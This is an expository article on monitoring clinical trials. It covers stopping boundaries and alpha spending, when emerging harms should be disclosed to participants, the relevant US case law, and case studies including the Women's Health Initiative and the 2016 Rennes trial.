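Boards often measure a difference between groups with a z-score, which is the difference divided by its standard error. The standard error is roughly how far the measured difference would typically be from the true difference by chance. If a drug has no effect, the z-score will fall outside the range from −1.96 to 1.96 only 5% of the time. Researchers conventionally call a result outside that range statistically significant.

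The 5% applies to a single look at the data. Early results fluctuate, and each extra look is another chance to mistake a fluctuation for an effect. With five evenly spaced looks, the chance that a useless drug will seem to work at least once is 14.2%, according to *Sequential Analysis*, a textbook chapter that cites 1969 calculations by Armitage and colleagues. The chapter gives 37.4% for 100 looks and 53% for 1,000. Five separate trials would produce at least one false alarm about 23% of the time. The chance is lower for five looks at one trial because each look includes all the earlier data.

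Klim McPherson, a statistician who had worked with Armitage, explained the problem to doctors in a two-page note in 1974. He showed that ten looks at the data raise the false-alarm rate to nearly 20%, and that a threshold of 1.07% at each look would bring it back to 5%. Wide adoption of such thresholds took decades. *Long overdue recognition of Klim McPherson's 1974 article on sequential analysis* (Gluud and Thorlund, 2025) explains that researchers in the 1970s worked with paper forms and hand calculators and seldom had interim data in time to use them. Ellenberg adds that in the early days investigators often did look at results as they came in, and it was not uncommon for them to stop a trial as soon as the results reached significance.

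### Stopping boundaries

A stopping boundary sets a stricter threshold for each look so that the false-alarm rate across the whole trial stays close to 5%. *Interim Analysis* (DeMets and Lan, 1994) compares three sets of boundaries for a trial with five evenly spaced looks. A board would consider stopping if the z-score reached the value shown, in either direction.

| Look | O'Brien–Fleming | Haybittle–Peto | Pocock |
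|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.56 | 3.5 | 2.41 |
| 2 | 3.23 | 3.5 | 2.41 |
| 3 | 2.63 | 3.5 | 2.41 |
| 4 | 2.28 | 3.5 | 2.41 |
| 5 (final) | 2.04 | 1.96 | 2.41 |

The O'Brien–Fleming value at look k is 2.04 × √(5/k). The formula is easier to understand if we give each batch of new participants its own z-score. The trial crosses the boundary when the running total of these scores reaches 4.56. At the first look, a single batch would need a z-score of 4.56, which would take a very large effect. By the fifth look, an average of about 0.9 per batch is enough.

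The Haybittle–Peto rule uses one very strict threshold for every interim look and the ordinary z-score of 1.96 at the end. The interim looks are so unlikely to cause a false alarm that they barely raise the overall chance of one. *Sequential Analysis* uses an interim z-score of 3, while *Guidance on interim analysis methods in clinical trials* (Ciolino, Kaizer and Bonner, 2023) requires a p-value below 0.001, or a z-score of about 3.3.

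Pocock's constant threshold makes it much easier to stop early, but it also requires a stronger result at the end. A trial that finishes with a z-score of 2.2 fails under Pocock but would succeed under the other two boundaries. To make up for this, the sponsor has to plan for more participants. Gluud and Thorlund say that most trial statisticians had come to favour the more conservative boundaries by the late 1990s or early 2000s.

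All three sets assume that the number and spacing of the looks are known in advance, but they rarely are. The Beta-Blocker Heart Attack Trial compared propranolol with a placebo in 3,837 heart attack survivors, and its board planned seven meetings with O'Brien–Fleming boundaries. At the sixth, the z-score for deaths was 2.82, above the boundary of 2.23. After a long discussion, the board stopped the trial almost a year early. Critics later pointed out that the meetings had followed the calendar, so the number of new deaths between them was uneven. It was also unclear what the boundaries would have been if the board had wanted an extra meeting.

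Lan and DeMets (1983) solved this with a method called alpha spending. Alpha is the false-alarm rate, and the method treats it as a budget for the whole trial. Before the first look, the planners choose a function that fixes how much of the budget the board may have spent by the time a fraction t of the expected information has arrived. In a survival trial, t is approximately the number of deaths so far divided by the number expected by the end. A function that imitates O'Brien–Fleming is

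α(t) = 2 − 2Φ(1.96/√t),

where Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below x. When t = 1, this equals the full 5%. At the halfway point it is only about 0.6%, whereas the function that imitates Pocock has already spent 3.1%. Whenever the board meets, the statistician calculates t and works out the boundary from the budget available.

A board could abuse this flexibility by scheduling extra meetings whenever results came close to the boundary. DeMets and Lan report that such abuse could at worst double the false-alarm rate, but that the effect is very small with the commonly used functions.

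Boundaries are guidelines, so a board may decline to stop a trial that has crossed one, for example because a drug that clearly works has also begun to show a serious side effect. Ellenberg thinks a board should otherwise keep to the boundary it agreed to. If members would disbelieve a large benefit even after the trial crossed the boundary, they should have asked for a stricter one at the start.

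### Why harm needs less proof

The boundaries in the table are symmetrical, but the FDA considers it usually appropriate to require less proof to stop a trial for harm than for benefit. A false claim of benefit could expose many future patients to a useless drug, and participants bear the risk while a board waits for firmer proof of harm. The board also doesn't need to prove that the drug is worse than a placebo, because people have little reason to keep taking a drug whose benefits probably don't outweigh its harms.

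The protocol *A multi-centre, randomized, double-blind, placebo-controlled clinical trial of the efficacy and safety*, for a study of chloroquine and other drugs, sets boundaries for looks at the data after 25%, 50% and 75% of the trial. They are 4.33, 2.96 and 2.36 for benefit, and 2.37, 2.37 and 2.36 for serious adverse events. The lower boundaries for harm give extra protection at the first two looks, and by the third the two standards are the same.

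A board may need to stop a trial early to protect participants. The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial tested drugs that suppress irregular heartbeats, and its board ended it after fewer than 10% of the expected events because the drugs were unexpectedly harmful. The O'Brien–Fleming formula above would have required a z-score above 6 at that stage, but the trial's planners had chosen a spending function that was less conservative early on.

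A board can also stop a trial too readily, ending research on a good drug because of a chance excess of side effects. The FDA therefore advises boards to look at effectiveness even when they are monitoring safety. If the drug seems to be preventing deaths, a board may reasonably want a more precise estimate of the liver risk before it recommends anything drastic.

### Nine injuries against three

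Suppose that at the third of five planned looks, 9 of the 1,000 people on the drug have had a serious liver injury, compared with 3 of the 1,000 on the placebo. The difference is 6 per 1,000. Over both groups the rate is 12 in 2,000, or 0.006, so the standard error of the difference is

√(0.006 × 0.994 × 2/1,000) ≈ 0.00345

and the z-score is 0.006/0.00345, or about 1.7. The 95% confidence interval runs from about −1 to 13 extra injuries per 1,000. The drug may do nothing to the liver, or it may injure about one person in 80 who would otherwise have been fine.

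This is well short of every boundary in the table. With three injuries in the placebo group, it would take 14 in the drug group to reach the O'Brien–Fleming value of 2.63, and 13 to reach even the looser safety boundary in the chloroquine protocol.

The z-score slightly overstates the evidence, because the normal approximation is rough with so few injuries. If the drug were harmless, each injury would be equally likely to fall in either group, like a coin toss. In 12 tosses, nine or more heads come up about 7% of the time. Boards also compare many kinds of adverse event, and a board that tests 40 of them at the 5% threshold should expect about two significant differences even if the drug causes none of these events. A recommendation to stop the trial on this evidence alone would be hard to defend.

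A participant, unlike the board, is deciding whether to stay in the trial herself. Her best estimate is that the drug seriously injures one extra person in every 167. That may be enough for her to leave if she is taking it for a mild complaint, even though the estimate could turn out to be wrong. If the drug might prevent a second heart attack, she may prefer to stay. A statistician who started with no view about how the injuries would divide between the groups would now put the chance that the drug raises the injury rate at about 95%. That is probably too high, given how many kinds of harm the board is checking, but nobody would need to be anywhere near that sure before deciding to avoid a liver injury.

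The consent form's figure of about 3 in 1,000 is also in doubt. If that rate were exactly right, nine or more injuries among 1,000 people would occur only about 0.4% of the time. So the evidence that the form's figure is too low could be much stronger than the evidence that the drug is to blame, depending on where the figure came from. If researchers derived it from three injuries among 1,000 earlier volunteers, it is as uncertain as the placebo rate, and comparing the drug group with it gives the same z-score of 1.7.

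Telling participants about a risk should require less evidence than stopping a trial. Stopping takes the drug away from everyone and may mean nobody finds out whether it works, while telling participants lets each of them decide whether to continue. The US consent rules refer to findings that may relate to willingness to continue, and an excess of 6 per 1,000 can affect that willingness at a z-score of 1.7.

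The FDA notes that a monitoring board's threshold for recommending that a trial be terminated may be higher than the threshold for reporting a potential serious risk to the agency. It would be strange to require stronger evidence for telling participants about such a risk than for telling the regulator.

With a very low threshold, participants would hear about every chance imbalance. They would get several false alarms in a long trial, and might stop taking a useful drug or start ignoring the warnings. Disclosing interim results can also damage the trial, which raises the separate question of whether the board may stay silent. But the false alarms are manageable if the charter names a few serious harms in advance and sets a threshold for telling participants about each of them. For liver injury, the threshold might be an estimated excess of at least 5 per 1,000 and a 90% chance that the true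 excess is above zero. Nine cases against three would probably qualify. In its draft, the FDA recommends that the charter include rules for interim analyses and confidentiality, but it doesn't recommend a threshold of this kind.

### Options short of stopping

A board that is worried but not convinced can recommend something less than ending the trial. The FDA's draft gives these examples:

- changing the entry criteria or screening, if the risk seems concentrated in one group of people
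- lowering the dose, changing the schedule or dropping one arm of a trial that has several
- informing current and future participants through a changed consent form, and in some cases re-consenting the current ones
- suspending enrolment or treatment until the board has resolved an uncertainty.

In the liver trial, the board might recommend excluding people with existing liver disease, or pausing new enrolment for a month while doctors re-examine the 12 cases. The FDA mentions closer monitoring as a response to worrying results from other trials, and it would be sensible here too. A monthly blood test could catch some injuries before they became serious.

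The FDA presents changed consent forms and re-consent as measures that may reduce the risk of adverse events. An updated form can, for example, help a participant recognise jaundice as a reason to stop taking the tablets and call the doctor. But she will only receive that form if the sponsor accepts the board's recommendation to update it. The FDA advises sponsors to inform it of every safety-related recommendation from a board, including any to tell participants about an emerging concern, so the agency can object if the sponsor refuses.

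### What a board can miss

Boards are poor at detecting rare harms because trials are too small. If the drug triples the rate of liver injury, from 3 to 9 per 1,000, a trial with 1,000 people in each group would have only about a 40% chance of detecting the increase, even with a single final analysis at the ordinary 1.96 threshold. Raising that chance to 80% would take roughly 2,600 people in each group. If the drug also causes a different injury in one person in 2,000, and that injury never happens without the drug, there is a 61% chance that none of the 1,000 people taking it will have that injury.

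One remedy is to combine evidence from several trials of the same drug. Their boards can share confidential results when an unexpected problem appears in one trial, or a single board can oversee them all. The FDA wants charters to settle in advance how boards would share results, because each additional person who sees interim data could leak it.

Late harms are a different problem, because a larger trial of the same length won't reveal them. The FDA's 2006 guidance recommends that monitoring generally continue until follow-up is complete, even if treatment ended long before. But monitoring can detect only harms that appear during follow-up, so a two-year trial would miss a cancer that takes ten years to develop. Stopping early for benefit shortens follow-up further. The board of the propranolol trial recognised this when it had good evidence that the drug worked for three years, but would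 lose the chance to learn about its effects over five years if the trial ended.

Boards can also miss harms that nobody thought to measure. The statistician can compare only what doctors have recorded, and the FDA advises boards not to routinely review every adverse event one by one. Planners can watch closely for a harm they suspect, as the Women's Health Initiative's planners did for breast cancer. But if a drug made people gamble recklessly and the trial's forms didn't cover money or behaviour, the two groups might look identical in the board's closed session. Some participants would notice the change in themselves but have little reason to mention it to a trial doctor who was asking about other things, such as their liver.

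## May an emerging risk be kept from participants while a trial goes on?

Suppose the board of the liver trial has seen nine injuries on the drug against three on the placebo, and recommends continuing the trial. The researchers have promised to tell participants about any significant new findings, and this excess probably counts as one. But under the FDA's 2006 guidance, interim data by treatment group should generally go only to the board and the statisticians who prepare its analyses, so the researchers who made the promise don't have the finding.

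Eckstein (2019), in *Assessing the legal duty to use or disclose interim data*, quotes the National Cancer Institute's template consent form, under which study doctors will tell participants about new information that may affect their health or their willingness to continue. In a blinded trial, the doctor can pass on information from other studies but not the comparison between the trial's own treatment groups, which matters most to her patients.

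A board could disclose every comparison it has seen, or it could tell participants only that liver injuries look more common on the drug. Some of the best arguments for confidentiality are against disclosing full results and are much weaker against a short warning.

### The case for confidentiality

Early results are unstable. Eckstein describes a trial in acute myeloid leukaemia that compared five courses of chemotherapy with four. Interim reviews suggested that the fifth course greatly improved survival. The board kept the trial going because such a large benefit seemed medically implausible and relapses had not fallen to match. By the end, survival was the same in both groups. If the board had published the early figures, many patients might have had an extra course of chemotherapy without living longer.

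A leak can also ruin a trial. The Light Study tested whether Contrave, an anti-obesity drug, was safe for the heart. A small team at the drug's maker had confidential access to interim results so that it could apply for FDA approval. After a quarter of the expected events, Contrave looked like one of the most effective heart drugs in history. The news reached more than 100 people, including company directors with a financial interest in the outcome. The FDA decided that the study could no longer show whether Contrave was safe for the heart and that the company would need a new trial. The steering committee then ended the study. The apparent benefit had disappeared by the time researchers analysed half of the expected events.

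Both examples involve a benefit that wasn't real. A false warning of harm hurts participants less, since they lose only a drug that nobody has yet shown to work, but it can still weaken the trial. Suppose 20% of the drug group hear about the liver injuries and stop taking their tablets. Researchers normally still count them in the drug group, because removing them would make the groups less comparable. The measured effect would then shrink to about 80% of its true size, and the trial would need 1/0.8², or about 1.56 times, as many participants to detect it. New participants may also be harder to find. *Value of information* mentions the worry that patients will prefer whichever treatment looks better in a preliminary analysis.

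Defenders of confidentiality can add that participants agreed to it by joining a trial in which a board would watch the results and decide when to act. Most people would also rather have experts interpret the z-scores than do it themselves.

People who work on trials mostly support keeping comparative results confidential. Borg Debono, Mbuagbaw and colleagues (2018), in *Survey of professional views on sharing interim results*, invited about 3,136 members of two professional societies to answer an online survey and received 371 responses (12%), of which 202 were complete. They asked whether boards should share four kinds of interim result with anyone outside the board:

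| Interim result | Against sharing |
|---|---|
| Event rate in both groups combined | 94 of 262 (36%) |
| Event rate in the control group | 149 of 237 (63%) |
| Chance that the trial will succeed if the effect seen so far continues | 144 of 224 (64%) |
| Chance that the trial will succeed if the effect is as large as planners expected | 126 of 208 (61%) |

Borg Debono and colleagues recommend against sharing even the combined rate, because people will use it to guess how each group is doing. This would be easy in the liver trial, where the combined rate is 6 per 1,000. Anyone who trusts the consent form's background rate of 3 per 1,000 will conclude that the drug group's rate is about 9 per 1,000.

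The survey provides less evidence about warnings. Asked whether boards should share anything else, 101 of 210 respondents said yes, and 50 of them named safety concerns, in some cases so that investigators could ask participants for new consent. Respondents had to raise this themselves, so the other 160 didn't necessarily oppose it. The sample is also a poor guide to what participants would accept, because 156 of the 203 people who gave their profession were statisticians and two were ethics specialists.

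### The case for telling participants

The argument from prior agreement seems to treat two decisions as one. A participant who accepts a monitoring board lets it decide whether the trial continues, but not obviously whether she stays in it. She agreed to wait for the results when the consent form listed the risk of serious liver injury as 3 in 1,000, which is different from agreeing to take the drug while the people monitoring it suspect the risk is 9 in 1,000.

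A monitoring board is a good judge of whether a trial is worth finishing, but a poor substitute for a participant's own judgement about whether to take the next tablet. The board also has to consider future patients, who benefit if she stays in the trial and it reaches a clear answer. One could object that delegation always covers things nobody foresaw, and that a client who gives an investment manager full discretion can't complain that she never approved a particular loss. But the manager, unlike the board, is supposed to act only for the person who delegated the decision.

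Stopping rules may not cover the outcomes a participant cares about. The rule for the Heart Protection Study, which tested a cholesterol-lowering drug, was based only on deaths. Eckstein reports that by the second year there was strong evidence (p < 0.001) of a difference in heart attacks, strokes and similar events, with an absolute reduction of 1.7 percentage points. A participant could reasonably have wanted to know that the drug might lower her risk of a stroke, whether or not it also lowered her risk of death.

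*Is it ethical to keep interim findings of randomised controlled trials confidential?* describes confidentiality as vital to a trial's integrity and social value. It also sets out critics' charges that withholding findings deceives participants, fails to respect them and is inconsistent with valid informed consent. Whether it deceives them depends on what researchers told them at the start. There is no deception if the consent form explained that the trial's monitoring board would keep early signs of harm to itself. But participants who read only that their doctor would tell them about new findings will take silence to mean that no signs of harm have emerged.

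Lilford, Braunholtz and colleagues (2001), in *Monitoring clinical trials*, went much further and argued that interim data should be public. According to a reply by Sheila Bird, a statistician at the UK's Medical Research Council, they thought openness would make consent better informed, counter paternalism and help the public understand uncertainty. They also appealed to freedom of information. In an earlier conference abstract, Lilford, Edwards and Braunholtz (1999) considered the main practical objection, that releasing interim results leads to premature changes in practice, and found the evidence for it neither convincing nor consistent.

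The usual practice is awkwardly inconsistent. If a different trial of the same drug published nine liver injuries in the drug group against three in the control group, researchers would have to consider telling their own participants, yet participants are told nothing when the same injuries occur in their own trial. The difference has a practical justification, since nobody can protect a trial from results that are already public. But it can't be justified on the grounds that nine against three is too weak to matter to a participant.

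In her reply, Bird complained that Lilford and colleagues hadn't explained how trials should change once patients could see the results, but she did not defend secrecy. Bird (2001), in *Monitoring clinical trials*, revived a 1994 proposal that lets each new participant choose 30:70, 50:50 or 70:30 odds of receiving treatment A or B. Someone who leans towards B can then join without accepting an even chance of A. Researchers compare treatments only among people who chose the same odds, so the comparisons remain fair, and shifts in people's choices show how they interpreted the interim data. The board could close an option if the results went against it.

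This is a clever way to keep recruiting after disclosure. A 30:70 split needs only about 19% more participants than an even split for the same precision. But as of 2001 Bird knew of no trial that had used the method, and it doesn't help a woman who enrolled last year and is already taking the drug.

A few trials have released interim results and continued. QUARTZ, which tested whole-brain radiotherapy for lung cancer that had spread to the brain, was close to shutting down because too few patients were joining. Its committees decided to release the interim results before seeing them, so they could not release only convenient ones. According to *Releasing interim results from a randomised clinical trial*, they presented data on the first 151 patients to investigators and stressed the limitations. Recruitment rose from an average of 7.3 patients a month in July 2010 to 10 by August 2011. Other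 changes during that period may have contributed to the rise, and the results were presented to doctors rather than participants.

*Interim results in clinical trials* compares QUARTZ with GRIT, a trial of two approaches to delivering babies who were growing poorly in the womb. GRIT's planners scheduled regular releases of interim results from the start. In both trials, the treatments were already in wide use and doctors disagreed about them, so an uncertain interim result gave people a reason to continue. A new drug that participants can get only by joining a trial is a harder case. These two examples show that disclosure doesn't always ruin a trial, but not how often it would.

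### Does equipoise answer the objection?

Equipoise is honest uncertainty about which of two treatments is better. It usually justifies letting chance choose a patient's treatment. If nobody knows whether the drug is better than the placebo, doctors aren't giving either group a treatment they know to be worse. Eckstein describes a stopping boundary as the point where the results are conclusive enough to end this uncertainty. One could then argue that, until the trial crosses a boundary, participants aren't missing anything they need to know.

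Experts can be uncertain which arm of a trial is better overall while a particular participant has good reason to prefer one. Lilford and colleagues define equipoise by the patient's own expected utility, the value she places on each possible outcome weighted by its probability.

Suppose the best estimates are that the drug prevents 8 heart attacks per 1,000 people and causes 6 liver injuries. Someone who thinks a liver injury is half as bad as a heart attack would score the drug at 8 − 0.5 × 6 = 5, a net benefit. Someone who thinks it is twice as bad would get 8 − 2 × 6 = −4, a net harm. Only someone who considers a liver injury about a third worse than a heart attack would be indifferent. Both estimates are uncertain, but so is every figure people use to decide whether to take a medicine.

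This also explains why disclosure needn't end recruitment. Interim data can move some patients out of equipoise and others into it. A patient who had insisted on the new drug may accept randomisation once the drug looks less impressive.

A board's decision to continue a trial can depend heavily on which outcome it considers. In 1992, researchers began testing whether tamoxifen, already a breast cancer treatment, could prevent the disease in women at high risk. Almost 14,000 women had joined by 1997. When the board first saw the results in March 1995, 70 of the 106 breast cancers were in the placebo group. By March 1997, tamoxifen had roughly halved the incidence of invasive breast cancer, with a p-value of 0.000011. The board still voted to continue because it wanted to know more about long-term side effects, and it stopped the trial a year later.

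The board may well have been uncertain whether tamoxifen did more good than harm overall. But a woman on the placebo whose main fear was breast cancer might not have been, and she could have asked her own doctor for tamoxifen, which was already on the market. Eckstein thinks the news would probably have changed many participants' willingness to stay. Equipoise can therefore justify offering or continuing a randomised trial, but not withholding information that would end a participant's own uncertainty.

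### What the law requires

In principle, US law gives participants a fairly strong claim to be told. In 1978, a federal court agreed that researchers had a continuing duty to notify participants of emerging risks, even after treatment had ended. The women who sued had unknowingly received the hormone diethylstilbestrol from researchers during pregnancy, but they lost because they couldn't show that they themselves had been injured. A few courts have also treated the consent form as a contract, so its promise to share new findings might be enforceable by itself.

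In 2001, Maryland's highest court went further in *Grimes v Kennedy Krieger Institute*, a case about children in a study of cheaper ways to reduce lead in homes. It held that researchers owed the children and their parents "full, detailed, prompt, and continuing warnings" of hazards that arose during the research. The judges noted that researchers have a reason to withhold bad news, since participants who hear it may leave and spoil the study. On reconsideration, the court said the ruling was precedent only for its conclusion that the case should not have ended without a trial.

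In July 2018, Eckstein searched two large legal databases and found 21 US cases about an alleged duty to use or disclose interim data. Participants or patients brought only four of them; shareholders brought the other 17.

Blinding was a successful defence in *White v Kennedy Krieger Institute* (2015), which concerned a trial of a drug for children with moderate lead exposure. A data centre received the blood results and notified the institute only if a child's level exceeded a set threshold. An appeal court held that the institute had no duty to pass on lower readings, because the protocol prevented it from having them. A doctor can reasonably be excused for failing to disclose something she didn't know, but if the duty goes no further, researchers can avoid it by designing a trial in which nobody who knows about a risk speaks to participants.

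In *Kinkaid v Inzucchi*, a woman suing the manufacturer of pioglitazone, a diabetes drug, wanted to know which treatment 11 participants with bladder cancer had received in a continuing trial. The court refused her request to protect the trial, and noted that the monitoring board had raised no concern. In the final count, there were 12 cases on the drug and 8 on the placebo, a difference that chance could easily explain. Eckstein worries that the protocol gave the board very wide discretion about when to raise a concern, so its silence was weaker evidence of safety than the court assumed.

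In *Matrixx Initiatives v Siracusano*, the Supreme Court held that reports of side effects can be material to a reasonable investor without being statistically significant. Such reports can surely also matter to a participant deciding whether to keep taking the drug. But shareholders lost every case in which they asked a court to infer that a company knew its blinded results.

Eckstein concludes that duties to disclose interim data exist in theory but that participants will rarely be able to enforce them. She found no lawsuit against a monitoring board, possibly because such disputes settle before judgment. Ellenberg writes that colleagues have advised on cases involving board members and that all of them ended in confidential settlements, which a search of court decisions would miss.

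### The Women's Health Initiative

The Women's Health Initiative hormone trial is the best-known case in which a board warned participants but let the trial continue. Between 1993 and 1998, researchers enrolled 16,608 women aged 50 to 79 and randomly assigned them to oestrogen plus progestin or a placebo. Many doctors believed the hormones would protect women's hearts, and the main safety concern was breast cancer.

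By late 1999, the board had noticed small but consistent increases in heart attacks, strokes and blood clots among women taking the hormones, though none had crossed a stopping boundary. In 2000 and again in 2001, at the board's direction, the investigators wrote to participants about these increases and explained that the trial was continuing because the balance of risks and benefits was still uncertain.

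On 31 May 2002 the board recommended stopping the trial, after an average of 5.2 years of follow-up instead of the planned 8.5. The breast cancer results had crossed the boundary for stopping, and an index that combined the main outcomes suggested overall harm. The investigators published the results in *JAMA* that July. A hazard ratio compares how quickly events occur in two groups, so 1.29 means the rate was 29% higher among participants taking the hormones.

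| Outcome | Hazard ratio (95% confidence interval) | Difference per 10,000 women each year |
|---|---|---|
| Coronary heart disease | 1.29 (1.02–1.63) | 7 more |
| Stroke | 1.41 (1.07–1.85) | 8 more |
| Blood clot in the lung | 2.13 (1.39–3.25) | 8 more |
| Invasive breast cancer | 1.26 (1.00–1.59) | 8 more |
| Colorectal cancer | 0.63 (0.43–0.92) | 6 fewer |
| Hip fracture | 0.66 (0.45–0.98) | 5 fewer |

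The final analysis of coronary heart disease, published in 2003, gave a slightly lower hazard ratio of 1.24.

The heart disease results had still not crossed their boundary when the trial stopped. If the board had waited for that before telling anyone, participants would have heard nothing about heart attacks until the trial was over. Instead, they learned of the risk about two years earlier, and the warnings were right about the direction of all three harms.

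The trial also produced a clear answer after the letters. By the end, 42% of women in the hormone group and 38% in the placebo group had stopped taking their tablets at some point, but the researchers lost contact with only about 3.5% of participants. Nobody can say how many women stopped because of the letters, because there was no similar group who didn't receive them. A trial with 2,000 participants might have been less likely to produce a clear answer with so many people stopping.

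A woman could reasonably have stayed in the trial. The added risk was seven cases of heart disease per 10,000 women each year, or about one in 1,400, and someone with fragile bones might have accepted that for a lower risk of hip fracture. Another woman might have read the same letter and left, and the board didn't have to decide which of them was right.

The tamoxifen trial is an uncomfortable contrast, because the evidence was far stronger and participants heard nothing. However, telling participants on placebo would have given them a reason to take tamoxifen, which could have ended the comparison. Letters about the harms of hormones did less damage to the comparison because they gave women in both groups a reason to stop. A board therefore has a better excuse for withholding an early benefit than an early harm.

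### Can participants be told without losing the trial?

An easy improvement would be to explain confidentiality in the first consent form. Participants should read that a board will compare the groups and may see early signs of harm or benefit that their own doctor won't know about. This removes the deception, but it doesn't give people much to agree to unless the form also states how strong the evidence of serious harm must be before they hear of it. Someone who would want to know about a 90% chance of extra liver injuries could then decline to join a trial whose board would wait for near certainty.

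That requires a separate threshold for telling participants, such as an estimated excess of at least 5 serious liver injuries per 1,000 people and a 90% chance that the true excess is above zero. If the drug is harmless and 3 in 1,000 people in each group have an injury, a single analysis of 1,000 people per group would produce a false warning about 3% of the time. With four such harms on the list, the chance of at least one false warning would be about one in eight, and repeated analyses would raise it further. If the drug increases the rate from 3 to 9 per 1,000, participants would have about a 65% chance of being told after that single analysis, compared with about 40% if the board waited for ordinary statistical significance.

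Those odds seem acceptable for a serious injury but not for headaches, so the list should be short. Boards could prevent some false warnings by asking other trials for their interim data. In *Data sharing among data monitoring committees and responsibilities to patients and science*, Chalmers, Altman and colleagues (2013) say boards may need to do this anyway to protect participants.

A warning gives the sponsor some information about the results. If the sponsor knows that there have been 12 liver injuries and that the excess has reached the threshold, it can work out that at least nine were on the drug. But it doesn't learn whether the drug works, which is the information most likely to tempt it to change the trial. Participants don't learn which treatment they are taking. The excess on the drug is 6 per 1,000, so a participant with an even chance of being on it has an expected excess of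 3 per 1,000. A woman who decides to leave may want to know which group she was in, and the letter should tell her whether she can find out.

But boards normally advise the sponsor, who may not want to send the letter. A charter could let the board send a proposed warning directly to the ethics committee, which would check the wording and instruct the hospitals to contact every participant. The committee would need only the harm, the estimated size of the excess and its uncertainty, not the full interim results. Participants' doctors would need the same information on the same day, because worried people will phone them.

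This arrangement works only if the committee is willing to act. The *Grimes* judges doubted that ethics committees always would be, describing them as primarily "in-house organs" that may care too much about a study's success. A committee can also delay a letter for weeks by arguing over its wording. The charter should therefore include an approved draft letter for each harm on the list, with blanks for the numbers, and set a deadline of a few days for sending it.

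## What happens when participants are asked again, and when they are not told?

A deadline of a few days is reasonable when a risk emerges slowly from comparing two groups, but some risks leave much less time. In January 2016, a research clinic in Rennes, France, sent a volunteer to hospital on a Sunday evening and gave the other seven people in his group their next dose about eleven hours later, without first telling them anything about his condition.

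### The Rennes trial

The trial was the first to test BIA 10-2474 in humans. The drug was meant to raise levels of a cannabis-like substance that the body makes. The Portuguese company Bial sponsored the trial and hired the French company Biotrial to run it. The healthy volunteers were paid but could expect no medical benefit, so they had little reason to accept a new risk.

By the end of 2015, dozens of people had taken single doses of up to 100 mg or daily doses of up to 20 mg without a serious adverse event. The next eight participants were to take a daily dose for ten days, six of them 50 mg of the drug and two a placebo. All eight started on the same day. Two inspectors from IGAS, the French government's inspectorate for social affairs, later reconstructed what happened (d'Autume and Duhamel, 2016, *Enquête sur des incidents graves*).

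| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| Wednesday 6 January | The eight volunteers take their first dose. |
| Sunday 10 January, morning | One volunteer reports mild symptoms, which pass. |
| Sunday, about 18:30 | Other volunteers alert staff to his condition, and the duty doctor finds alarming signs. |
| Sunday, 20:23 | A Biotrial doctor asks for his transfer to the university hospital. |
| Monday 11 January, from 8:00 | The other seven volunteers take their sixth dose. |
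| Monday, about 9:00 | A Biotrial doctor phones the hospital for news. |
| Monday afternoon | Bial and Biotrial suspend dosing. |
| Wednesday to Friday | The other five people who took the drug enter hospital. |
| Thursday 14 January | Biotrial formally reports the serious adverse event to the French medicines agency. |

The first volunteer died a few days after reaching hospital. Four of the other five had serious neurological problems, and the fifth had no symptoms but stayed in hospital for observation.

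Biotrial's staff had good reason to worry before Monday's dose. Their letter to the hospital had mentioned a possible link with the drug. The hospital had suggested sending the man back if his brain scan was normal, but Biotrial's night doctor refused because he didn't think the clinic could monitor the patient properly. He told the colleague responsible for the morning doses that he had refused at around 7:55. Staff later told the inspectors that they had expected the man to return, that the hospital hadn't called and, in one comment, that nobody had asked themselves the question.

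### What the inspectors found

D'Autume and Duhamel identified three major failings. Biotrial continued dosing without finding out how the patient was. It did not inform the other volunteers or ask them to confirm their consent. Bial and Biotrial were also late to notify the authorities, which the inspectors treated as a failing of a different order from the first two.

Biotrial had promised in the consent form to tell volunteers about significant new information that might affect their willingness to continue. The inspectors also cited a French law that they read as requiring investigators to seek consent again after an adverse event.

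Biotrial disputed this, arguing that it had no significant new medical information at 8:00 on Monday because the patient's deterioration only became apparent after 9:00. It also argued that no law requires fresh consent after every adverse event, and that investigators must first establish whether the drug was the cause.

The inspectors replied that they were accusing Biotrial of failing to ask about the man's condition, not of hiding what it knew. A phone call before the morning dose would have shown that he had not improved overnight and that the hospital had called the neurology doctor back at 7:30 and repeated its request for an urgent MRI scan. In their view, Biotrial should have sought consent again even if his condition had been stable.

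Biotrial is right that re-consenting everyone after every headache would be absurd, but a suspected drug reaction that puts one of eight people in hospital is much more serious. Waiting to establish the cause would also have made re-consent useless, because the volunteers had to decide before the next dose. When the inspectors published their final report in May, four months later, nobody yet knew how the drug might have caused the injuries.

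The claim to have had no new information is the weakest of the three, because researchers can't escape a duty to disclose harm by not looking for it. The other volunteers had noticed that the man was ill, but they didn't know that a doctor suspected the drug.

Re-consent would still have been a poor substitute for stopping, because healthy people should not take a drug, even willingly, while doctors investigate whether it has just put someone in hospital. But a duty to inform the participants would have helped, because a doctor would have had to find out what was wrong with the patient before explaining it to seven people. The phone call to find out would probably have led Biotrial to cancel the sixth dose, though nobody can say how much harm that dose did.

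The protocol made it easier for staff to continue dosing because it had a rule for suspending dose increases if at least half of a group had severe adverse events, but no rule for stopping doses within a group. The inspectors also found no written Biotrial procedure for this situation. It would have been enough to require that, if a participant went to hospital and the drug might be responsible, nobody took another dose until an investigator had spoken to the hospital and to the other participants.

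### How people respond when researchers ask

Most evidence about re-consent comes from much less urgent cases, where researchers want to use stored samples or data in a new way. For example, since 2008 the US National Institutes of Health has required researchers it funds to submit certain genetic data, without names, to a central database called dbGaP. Many people had joined studies before this rule existed and had never agreed to have their data shared this way.

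*Glad you asked* (Ludman, Fullerton and colleagues, 2010) describes a long-running US study of ageing and dementia that asked 1,340 participants for permission to share their data. Of these, 1,159 (86%) agreed, 152 declined and 29 turned out to be ineligible. The researchers then surveyed 365 of those who agreed, and 69% said it was very important that they were asked. In the same survey, 67% thought it would have been unacceptable for researchers only to notify them, and 40% objected to an opt-out system, in which researchers share the data unless a participant refuses.

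Everyone in the survey had agreed to share their data, so an opt-out system would probably have led to the same use of it. The 40% seem to have objected to the method, whatever the outcome. People who declined to share their data might well have objected more often, but the survey didn't include them.

These results don't show that notification is inadequate in a drug trial, where a participant who hears about a liver risk can refuse the next tablet. Someone who learns that her data are already in a federal database can do little about it.

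Wallace and colleagues collected results from several other long-running studies. Agreement was high in all of them:

| Study | What researchers wanted | Response |
|---|---|---|
| UK Cognitive Function and Ageing Study | Consent that properly explained how they used samples and data | 197 of 224 agreed (88%) |
| UK prostate cancer project, first site | Use in research on any disease, not only cancer | 77 of 79 agreed (97%) |
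| UK prostate cancer project, second site | The same | 269 of 313 agreed (86%) |
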